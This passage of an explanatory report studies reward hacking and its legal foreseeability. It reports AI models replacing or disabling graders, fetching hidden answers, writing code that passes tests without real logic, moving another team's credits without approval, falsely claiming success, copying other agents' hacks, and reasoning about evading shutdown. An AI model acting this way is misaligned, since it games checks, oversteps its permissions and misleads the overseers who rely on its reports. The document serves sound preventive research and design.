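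The same diagram can help with a redesign. For the click algorithm, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of actual clicks. The algorithm then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions. This works only if the prediction is based on the user's preferences before the algorithm influenced them.

### Conditions that predict each strategy class

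Many environments share the same few weaknesses, so a designer doesn't have to start from scratch each time. The following table combines the published lists of coding hacks with the path criterion, and no single source contains it.

| Strategy class | Condition that predicts it | What would remove or weaken the route |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the grader | The model can change the grader's code, settings or reference files, or run code inside its process | Keep the grader and its files out of the model's reach |
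| Obtaining the answer | The model can read the expected result, or a later version of the work that contains it | Remove the answer from everything the model can read |
| Fitting visible tests | The score covers a few known cases, while the task covers many | Score the work on cases the model hasn't seen |
| Persuading a judge or user | The score is an opinion that presentation can improve without better work | Check the work against facts that presentation can't change |
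| Exploiting simulator faults | The model can reach states in which the simulator departs from the real world | Limit those states, or repeat the check in a different simulator |
| Leaving the permitted scope on an impossible task | No permitted action earns the reward, but a forbidden one does | Remove the task, or reward an honest report that it can't be done |
| Using other agents | Another agent has access the model lacks, and the model can influence that agent | Put all the agents in one diagram and limit their combined access |
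| Gaining resources or keeping options open | More money, computing power or running time raises the score, and the model can get it | Cap the resource, or make the score independent of it |

The first three rows have the most support, because researchers who study coding agents have drawn up very similar lists. *FrogNano*, for example, counts finding the hidden tests in a future commit (a later saved version of the repository) or on the network as a hack. The row on other agents is more speculative, because it follows from the path criterion and not from measurements.

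The row on impossible tasks has experimental support. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to stop a cloud service from slowing down after its budget ran short. It could scale the service down or ask for more money, but it also had a tool that could take credits from another team without the required approval. Each model ran eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

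The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. With the official procedure open and the shortcut forbidden, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers made the official procedure impossible to complete, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. In versions that permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task cut its use by 7.6 percentage points. The behaviour therefore depended much more on which routes were open and useful, which a designer can check on paper, than on how urgent the prompt sounded.

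The structure of the task didn't determine what any particular model would do. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official procedure for the budget task was impossible, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The experiment tested finished models without training them further. In training, a reward for completing the task would reinforce GLM-5.1's behaviour but not GPT-5.5's.

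A small follow-up also gives some support for the remedy in that row. It tested the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. When the official procedure was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle reduced that to 4 of 18, and so did reminding them of the policy.

### Predicting what a model will neglect

A model can also do harm by neglecting something the grader doesn't measure, without tampering with anything. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who put their effort into whatever their employer can measure. They treat the model as dividing a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work. If the designer values quality *i* at *w_i* and the grader rewards it at *r_i*, the model behaves as though the quality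 were worth

λ*r_i* + (1 − λ)*w_i*.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the model's behaviour follows the grader rather than the designer's real goals. The first term is zero for any quality the grader doesn't measure.

Suppose a designer cares equally about whether code works and whether it is secure, but the tests check only whether it works. If both values and the reward for working code are 1, and λ is 0.5, then working code counts for 1 and security for 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model spends 80% of its effort on making the code work and 20% on security, while the designer would want an even split. Doubling the reward for working code changes the split to 90% and 10%.

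Wang and Huang say their index can predict the direction and relative severity of such distortions before deployment. The predicted direction is believable, and for this example fairly obvious. The severity depends on λ and on the designer's values, which are hard to estimate, and the simple ranking assumes that every quality is equally easy to produce. More importantly, the designer has to list the qualities first, so the index can't reveal any the designer didn't think of.

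They also argue that this problem grows with the number of tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and forty tools form 780. Unless spending on evaluation keeps up with the number of pairs, the share of relevant qualities that the grader covers falls towards zero. Route tracing also becomes harder, since a designer can check every pair of ten tools by hand but would struggle to do so for forty.

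### Why a theorem about all rewards predicts little

The proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy reward is hackable would be little use to a plaintiff as a substitute for this work. The result is so general because it covers all possible policies, including ones that training is unlikely to produce, so it doesn't show which harmful strategies a developer could have foreseen.

In the paper's cleaning-robot example, suppose the proxy now rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, this proxy is safe, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner. This changes if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5, even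 though it is worth 1.5 to the owner.

The theorem leaves almost no proxy safe because of mixtures like this one. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help. Considering only a finite list of policies does help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this by comparing only two policies, the best one under its repaired reward and a reference policy, and proves that this pair meets the definition of unhackable.

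Some hackable rewards are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its policy would score low but have enormous true value, so the reward would technically be hackable without being a concern. They also cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand and trained on them. Even though the proxies were built to study the problem, hacking occurred in only five of nine settings.

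*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition more usefully, to the policies that a training run actually passes through. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Suppose that, out of every 100 answers a model gives, the checker at first accepts 35 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, and later accepts 45 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. The wrong share of accepted answers has nearly tripled, but the model also gives more correct answers, so this isn't reward hacking in the strict sense. It would be if correct answers had fallen to 30. A user who relies on the wrong answers might not care about this distinction, so a developer should consider both the number of correct answers and the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

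### Do models seek power by default?

Another family of theorems concerns the class in the last row of the table. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any final goal. If training reliably produced such goals, every developer could foresee power-seeking without examining its own environment.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the underlying argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. Death is the best outcome in two of them and survival is best in the other four, because survival includes two of the three outcomes.

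*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result about actions that keep more options open. It compares two actions, where the possible futures after the first include a relabelled copy of those after the second. For any reward function, it considers every way of reassigning the function's values among the states. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, the first action is optimal in at least as many of these reassignments as the second. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so an action that leads to it is usually optimal in fewer reassignments than one that keeps more options open.

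The theorem concerns optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Trained models are rarely optimal and often observe only part of their environment. The most important assumption here, though, is that every reassignment of reward values counts equally toward "most." Developers don't choose among these reassignments at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

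Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the agent need not be optimal. It is enough that changing its parameters can redirect its choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. This condition even covers an agent that has no preferences and picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random, so that it survives two times out of three. The result is therefore more general, but the example also shows how much of it depends on counting outcomes.

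Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the argument to what an agent learns in training. They assume that training picks a goal at random from all those that would make the agent's training behaviour optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it met in training. Training put no constraint on the value of these new states. So for each goal that favours shutdown, we can swap the value of shutdown with the value of any of *n* states that the agent could keep revisiting, and each swap produces a goal that favours carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is 90% when *n* is 9.

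Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that it gives a lot of weight to the future. Their argument depends mostly on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random, but real training favours some goals over others in ways that nobody fully understands.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems don't show that AI will disempower humanity. One objection is that avoiding shutdown falls well short of seeking control over people. Another is a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should now choose Dreamland. Either they would, and the danger is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much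 like shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

His remaining objection matters most to a developer. An agent pursues the values it has, so facts about shuffled versions of those values reveal little about what it will do. A developer knows the actual reward and can check whether extra money or running time would increase it in a given environment, whereas the theorem gives the same result for every environment with the required structure. A more sympathetic paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), accepts that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but finds that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so the thesis predicts nothing. According to the paper, the thesis should predict more where an agent could gain near-absolute power.

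The limited evidence from training runs also counts against a general rule. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different stages of training, on the same 76 prompts. A judge model decided whether each answer showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share that did was 25.0% before the model learned from preferences and verifiable rewards, peaked at 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8%.

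These results come from one small model's written answers, so they provide little evidence about agents with real tools. A second judge agreed with the main one only 55% of the time at the peak but 88% of the time for the final version, so the final decline is more believable than the exact height of the peak. Either way, a developer couldn't have predicted this pattern from the general claim that reinforcement learning makes models seek power.

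### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Route tracing is based on the assumption that the reward is the source of the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that can occur even when the reward is correct. A model learns a goal that leads to good results throughout training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the results are bad.

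The standard example is the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) emphasises that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The diagram for this game has a path from the agent's moves through collecting the coin to the reward. The designer intended that path, so there is nothing to mark in step four.

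This differs from ordinary incompetence, in which the agent would reach neither the coin nor the end of the level. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that the usual remedies may therefore fail or do harm, since an agent that plans better will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals that fit the training suggests that a developer following the procedure should also ask what else was always true when the model earned its reward. In CoinRun, for example, the agent had always reached the end of the level. Suppose a coding model was trained with thorough, correct tests that it couldn't tamper with. Pursuing "make the tests pass" would then have earned the same reward as pursuing "make the software work" on every task. If a customer's repository contains a mistaken test, the model may break working code to pass it. A developer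 that plans to sell the model to companies with old and unreliable tests could foresee this.

However, a developer could keep asking this question indefinitely. Every training task might also have been in English, taken less than an hour and involved no other users. The developer can compare a list of these shared features with its plans for the product and vary in training those likely to change after release, but it can't vary them all. The list also doesn't show which of the possible goals the model has learned. If the developer had no reason to expect a feature to change, it would be hindsight to say that it could have derived the resulting failure.

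Thorstad doubts that failures like CoinRun will scale up to catastrophe, because many of the examples involve very simple systems. He argues that a language model can explain why collecting keys is pointless if the aim is to open chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. But rejecting a bad strategy when asked about it is different from avoiding one during a task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the runs in which models took a shortcut and confirmed 83 as attempts to complete the task. In 69 of those, the model had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits before it acted.

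## Using records of past reward hacking as notice

Route tracing covers only what the designer thinks to list, so a developer also needs to know what models have done elsewhere. Researchers have published catalogues of reward hacking since 2018. Engineers can use them as checklists, and lawyers can use them as evidence of notice. A developer has notice of a risk if it had information that should have alerted it to the risk, or if a court treats it as having had that information.

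### The first catalogues

One of the first collections comes from digital evolution, a field in which software makes randomly altered copies of candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. The scoring rule works like a reward. For years, researchers had told each other stories about experiments that went wrong in clever ways. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked the field's mailing lists for these stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors.

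Several of the anecdotes concern GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by this method and scores each attempt by the tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests checked that a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the tests compared the output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and every other candidate then received perfect scores. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

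In 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started a broader list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which merges earlier lists and takes new cases through a public form. An archived copy has 62 entries, the oldest from the early 1980s. Only one is dated after 2019, so the copy covers the period before language models worked as agents.

DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming drew on this list to explain the causes. In it, Krakovna and colleagues also warned about systems that didn't yet exist. They imagined a traffic-routing system whose designers had implicitly assumed that the road infrastructure's software had no security vulnerabilities. A clever enough agent might find some. They added that any objective has to be stored somewhere, such as on a computer or in a user's head, where an agent acting in the real world could tamper with it.

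The table below sorts ten entries from Krakovna's list into classes. The list credits the original accounts to Sims (1994), Wilke and colleagues (2001), Bird and Layzell (2002), Weimer, Ierymenko and Murphy (all 2013), and Christiano and colleagues (2017). The tic-tac-toe case comes from a 1997 university class and was reported by Lehman and colleagues.

| Date | Objective | Exploit | Strategy class |
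|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Move quickly over simulated ground | Grow tall and fall over | Raising the measure without doing the task |
| 1994 | Swim quickly in simulated water | Twitch, so that errors in the physics add up to free energy | Exploiting simulator faults |
| 1997 | Win at tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board | Play so far away that the opponents' programs run out of memory | Attacking other software |
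| 2001 | Survive a test that deletes fast-replicating organisms | Recognise the test and stop replicating during it | Behaving differently under test |
| 2002 | Turn a circuit into an oscillator | Act as a radio and pick up signals from nearby computers | Using something outside the task |
| 2013 | Match the answers in reference files | Delete the files | Altering the grader |
| 2013 | Pass the tests for a sorting program | Return an empty list | Fitting visible tests |
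| 2013 | Label images | Infer the labels from where the disk stores each image | Obtaining the answer |
| 2013 | Avoid losing at Tetris | Pause the game forever | Keeping options open |
| 2017 | Grasp a ball while a person watches by camera | Hover between the camera and the ball | Persuading a judge |

Route tracing also produced six of these classes. The catalogue adds the other four, of which the 2001 case is probably the most valuable. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and pause replication. Ofria then varied the inputs, and the organisms began performing the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, which let many of them pass the test. So by 2018 anyone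 could read that a test had trained its subjects to pass it, and that varying the inputs, an obvious repair, hadn't worked.

### Frontier models and coding agents

The older cases mostly involved games, simulated animals and small programs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found the same kinds of behaviour in models that companies were selling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model instead searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to time the code properly. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

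METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also be harder.

METR argues that o3's reward hacking, unlike that of the boat in CoastRunners, can't be explained by ignorance of what people wanted, because o3 could describe the user's intention correctly. When METR showed the model its plan for the graphics task and asked whether it fitted that intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for several changes to the prompt on a task where o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs. With these changes,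 the rate was 80% when the prompt told the model not to cheat, 70% when it told the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences mean little, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

The record has grown quickly since then. Researchers obtained the hacks in different ways, and some come from ordinary runs. METR (2025) followed its report with MALT, a set of manually reviewed transcripts that includes unprompted hacks and honest runs for comparison. Rogero also reports that the coding company Cursor audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

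In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether coding models look for answers even when there are none to find. Gui gave them 20 real problems from large projects such as Linux, blocked the network, and removed all later versions of the code from the repository. Nearly every model still searched for answers, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models first checked the project's history for the future fix, then read the version-control system's raw storage, and finally searched the rest of the disk. Some of the commands that Gui counts in the last and most serious group, such as listing installed packages, could have had an honest purpose, so the boundaries of that group are debatable, but the overall pattern is harder to explain innocently.

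In other datasets, researchers asked models for the hacks or wrote them. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to look for ways of passing 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks without doing the work. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks, or about 18%, were hackable, and sorted 3,632 successful hacks into eleven overlapping categories. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) list 54 kinds of coding hack. They built the list from earlier papers and had Claude write examples, which three software engineers checked. *RH-Detect* (2026) merges eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows under six headings. Developers can use all of these to find things to check, but ordinary runs are much stronger evidence that a model will do something unprompted.

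### Which classes were on record before 2020?

| Behaviour in 2025 or 2026 | Closest entry before 2020 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the evaluator with one that gives full marks | Delete the reference files (2013) | Same class |
| Take the answer from the scorer's memory or look for a later version of the code | Infer image labels from the disk (2013) | Same class |
| Submit code that passes the tests but has no real logic | Return an empty list (2013) | Same class |
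| Tell a user that unfinished work succeeded | Hover in front of the ball (2017) | Same class, though the hand made no false statement |
| Work out which benchmark is in use and decode its answer key | Recognise the test and play dead (2001) | Partial |
| Attack another company's computers to cheat on a test | Crash the opponents' programs (1997) | Weak |
| Copy a hack from another agent's work | None | New |

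The most common hacks belong to old classes. Of the 3,632 hacks that Bercovich and colleagues collected, 2,243 (about 62%) involve code that passes the tests without any real logic. The empty list is an earlier, very similar hack.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark test it was taking and went online for the encrypted answers, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. The organisms in the 2001 experiment could also recognise a test, but they had no answers to look up.

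Older records of reward hacking contain little about attacks on outsiders. The tic-tac-toe opponents were part of the game, whereas OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and others in July 2026, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. The passage about security vulnerabilities in DeepMind's April 2020 article is closer to this, but it was a prediction.

Across all the classes, the old systems in the table also differ from current ones in that they couldn't read instructions, so none of them could break a rule given in words. Developers can't now rely on a system to obey "do not edit the tests" just because it understands the instruction, though an engineer in 2019 might reasonably have hoped it would.

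### Hacks that pass between agents

Copying needs a closer look because it has no early entry and developers increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

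When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed its teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which no agent's work was labelled, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

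Some agents began cheating without first seeing a bad example. A single sentence telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, and many developers would write that sentence without much thought.

These results don't show that cheating always spreads from agent to agent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the large networks.

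*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* starts with hacks that models learned in training. The researchers gave small open models documents about how the testing software works, then trained them by reinforcement learning with a grader that had known loopholes. The models learned to hack even though the training prompt never mentioned hacking. The researchers then showed other models ten of the resulting programs, all written for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

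Those figures are for a hack that hides in a test configuration file, which looks like a normal part of the project. A cruder hack, which ends the program early, reached only 18.6% with Claude Opus 4.7. On hard problems, some hacks persisted along a chain of agents after the original source had left, but over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted them. Having an agent review the code reduced the number of hacks delivered, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

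A model's maker is a poor predictor of how much it will copy. In this study, a Claude model copied the most and a GPT model hardly copied at all, while the reverse was true in Vaid's experiments. Developers can't estimate a model's copying rate from last year's model or from a different kind of hack.

Neither study trained a group of agents in a shared workspace, but it is easy to infer that hacks could spread in one, because an agent that can read a successful hack doesn't have to discover it. If training rollouts share files or a memory, a hack that turned up once in 1,000 attempts might become common soon after its first success.

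### What a catalogue can't show

Krakovna's list has 62 entries but doesn't give the number of training runs they came from, so nobody can use it to calculate how often any class of reward hacking occurs. METR did report rates, which for the same model ranged from 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks to every run on another task. Researchers also disagree about whether stronger models hack more. Rogero cites two studies that mostly found they do and one that found the opposite.

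Catalogues also favour striking cases. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as a collection of "greatest hits", which would probably leave out a program that earned full marks for mediocre work. METR's experience suggests that many cases go unnoticed. When it compared its two detection methods on the same runs, both found the same two hacks, but one method missed two more and the second missed one.

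The entries also vary widely in weight. Apart from a few video games, Krakovna's list contains hardly any products that customers used. The image-labelling case rests on a comment in an online forum. Another entry, about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back, rests on a tweet.

Lehman and colleagues also warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, and ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. Sorting past incidents into categories adds to this problem. In a table written in 2026, deleting the reference files looks like a clear case of altering the grader, but in 2013 someone might have filed it as a bug in a comparison script, and a developer who read that entry would have drawn a much narrower lesson.

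### Does a published class put every developer on notice?

In the packing-machine case, where a coding agent rewrote a safety check, the injured worker's lawyer could compile an impressive file of past reward hacking, from the program that deleted its answer files in 2013 to METR's report of o3 replacing an evaluator. Reading the field's literature takes a professional developer very little effort, just as the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* could have been fitted with radios at little cost.

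The developer's lawyer would answer that the literature records so many kinds of hack that it doesn't indicate which one will appear in a given training run. Deshpande and colleagues alone list 54, and Krakovna's list includes simulated creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves. Treating a developer as on notice of every hack listed would amount to the strict liability that Lord Justice Diplock rejected in *Doughty*.

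General explanations of reward hacking don't help the worker's lawyer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking as a whole to strong optimisation against a reward that reduces complicated human aims to a simpler signal. That may well be right, but the explanation covers almost every reward, so it has the same limit as the theorem by Skalse and colleagues.

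The developer's reply is good if the catalogue has to serve as a forecast, but much weaker if the catalogue is a checklist. An engineer can find out whether the model can write to the test file without knowing the probability of tampering, and even 54 such checks would cost a frontier laboratory little. A published class of exploit should count as notice only when the planned environment has the condition that made the exploit possible and the setting is reasonably comparable.

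On that view, whether a developer had notice depends on when the evidence was published. In 2019, a developer training a language model to write code could have disputed whether GenProg, a distantly related system, was a fair comparison. After METR's report in June 2025, no frontier laboratory training coding agents could plausibly claim to be unaware that a model might alter its grader. The published evidence cited here of copying between agents dates from autumn 2026, so someone who designed a shared workspace in 2024 deserves more leeway than someone designing one now.

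The record also puts developers on notice that telling a model not to hack is an inadequate safeguard on its own. METR's prompts barely reduced o3's hacking, and Vaid's agents cheated despite being told not to. In the October paper on transmissible hacks, prompts that banned hacking during reinforcement learning delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

### What to write down

A developer that checks a planned environment against the catalogues should fill in a short record for each class before training starts. Here is an example for the coding environment with the editable test file.

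| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and catalogues checked | 1 December 2026; Krakovna's list, METR, Bercovich and colleagues |
| Class, and whether its condition is present | Altering the grader; yes, the model can write to the test file |
| Closest published case, and what differs | o3 replaced an evaluator in 2025; this model is smaller but has similar access |
| Known rate, and how researchers obtained it | From 0.7% of runs to every run, depending on the task; unprompted runs of a finished model, so a poor guide to training |
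| Decision and reason | Make the file read-only and run the tests in a separate process; one day's work |
| What would reopen the decision | Any rollout that changes a test result without changing the code; any new tool |

The developer should also record each class that doesn't apply, along with the fact that rules it out. A colleague should be able to verify that fact, so "the model has no network access" is more useful than "unlikely". If no rate is known, the developer should record that, because an invented percentage will look worse later than an admitted gap. The developer should add any strategy it derived itself and couldn't find in a catalogue, and repeat the check whenever the tools, the grader or the model changes.

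## Estimating when reward hacking will take over a training run and what it leads to

A developer that finds a way for a model to get unearned reward still has to judge whether the model will learn to exploit it before training ends. Researchers can now forecast this with some accuracy for known loopholes and small models. They agree much less about how a model that has learned to hack its reward will behave in other settings.

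### The chance of discovery

Suppose that, before training, a model uses some hack in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. The runs that Deng and colleagues recorded averaged about 59,000 rollouts each. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a run of that length includes the hack at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^59,000 ≈ 99.7%.

The run would include the hack about six times on average. A hack that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once during the run, and one that occurs once in a million would have a 6% chance.

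The same arithmetic makes it hard to rule a hack out by sampling. If *n* rollouts contain no hack, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To be confident that the run will contain fewer than one hack on average, the developer would have to sample about 177,000 rollouts without finding one, which is three times as many rollouts as the run contains.

In *reward hacking indicators*, the research group EleutherAI tries to estimate how often a model would hack its reward on its own. The method trains a copy of the model on hacks, then has the original model continue from the copy's reasoning. This makes hacks more frequent, and a statistical correction then adjusts for the increase. Early in training, however, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

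### Why some hacks spread and others don't

A hack that occurs six times may never take over a training run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Some such judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses from their starting model for 14 such patterns and found 19 instances, or about 1 in 9,200. They then trained that model for 76,800 attempts against a judge with known weaknesses. The model produced the patterns five times during training, and none of them took over.

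That is almost exactly the case in the calculation above, so 99.7% is the chance of discovering the hack, not the chance that it takes over. Whether a hack spreads depends on how often it earns the reward and how much each reward counts.

Most of these studies use GRPO, a training algorithm of the type described earlier, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group of attempts at the same problem. GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a hack is the only rewarded attempt in a group of eight, its adjusted reward is about 2.5. If seven of the eight are rewarded, each of those gets about 0.35. The same hack therefore gets an adjusted reward seven times as large on a problem the model hardly ever solves as on one it usually solves.

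To study hacks that do spread, Lyu and colleagues made the patterns more common by adding examples of them to the data they used to prepare the model. One of the patterns then took over in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

They could also predict which pattern would take over first. They calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying the rate at which the model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. Suppose one pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, while another appears in 1% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, the first is rewarded about 3.1 times a step and the second about 2.3 times, so the first should spread sooner despite its lower acceptance rate. In all 12 runs where a pattern took over, it was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting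 from the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right pattern in only six.

Auditing the grader without considering the model's habits can therefore lead developers to focus on the wrong flaw. Even fixing the right flaw may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading pattern in two runs, another took over, and the first takeover came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

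No pattern in their main runs took over with an exposure below 1.92 rewards a step. The 1-in-10,000 hack would earn about 0.03 a step, even if the judge always accepted it. Prime Intellect, a company that sells training services, is more pessimistic about rare hacks. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), it gave a small model a secret bonus for using a particular word in a story about an ancient forest. A word that appeared in 7.81% of stories at the start appeared in half of them after 11 steps, and one that started at 0.31% took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rare ones only take longer to spread.

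But even "Tuesday" started at 1 in 625, about 16 times as common as the hack in the calculation. The two experiments don't conflict, and they leave a wide range of rates that nobody has tested. In a very long run, slow hacks deserve more attention than Lyu and colleagues' 300-step runs suggest.

### Simulating a run in advance

Exposure mainly helps predict which hack will take over first. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict when a known hack will take over under a given training recipe. The recipe consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. They define hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks.

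The 325 runs covered 33 recipes for two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each run had one of the two planted loopholes described earlier, which let the model either supply its own test function or fit the example tests shown in the prompt. A detector labelled every rollout as correct, hacking or other.

The simulator doesn't run a language model at all. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities of the three kinds of behaviour. At each simulated step it selects the problems the recipe calls for, draws random outcomes using the stored probabilities, and then updates the probabilities for every problem. In simplified form, the update is

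*S*(next) ∝ α(*B*) × *S* + β(*B*).

*S* is the current set of probabilities and *B* is the batch of outcomes just drawn. The term α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. The ∝ means the simulator rescales the results so that each problem's probabilities add up to 1. Both terms can spread effects between problems, so a rewarded hack on a sorting problem can make hacks more likely on a geometry problem. The simulator weights each outcome roughly as GRPO would, by comparing its reward with those of other attempts at the same problem.

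In practice, it applies the update to the log-odds. Suppose a problem starts at 30% correct, 2% hacking and 68% other. If training adds 3 to the log-odds of hacking and leaves the ratio of correct to other unchanged, hacking rises to 29% and correct answers fall to 22%, even though training hasn't penalised them.

Deng and colleagues fitted α and β to ten real runs of the smaller model, choosing the values that made the behaviour recorded at each step most probable. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model 100 times each and compared the results with ten real runs of each recipe.

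| Basis for the prediction | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
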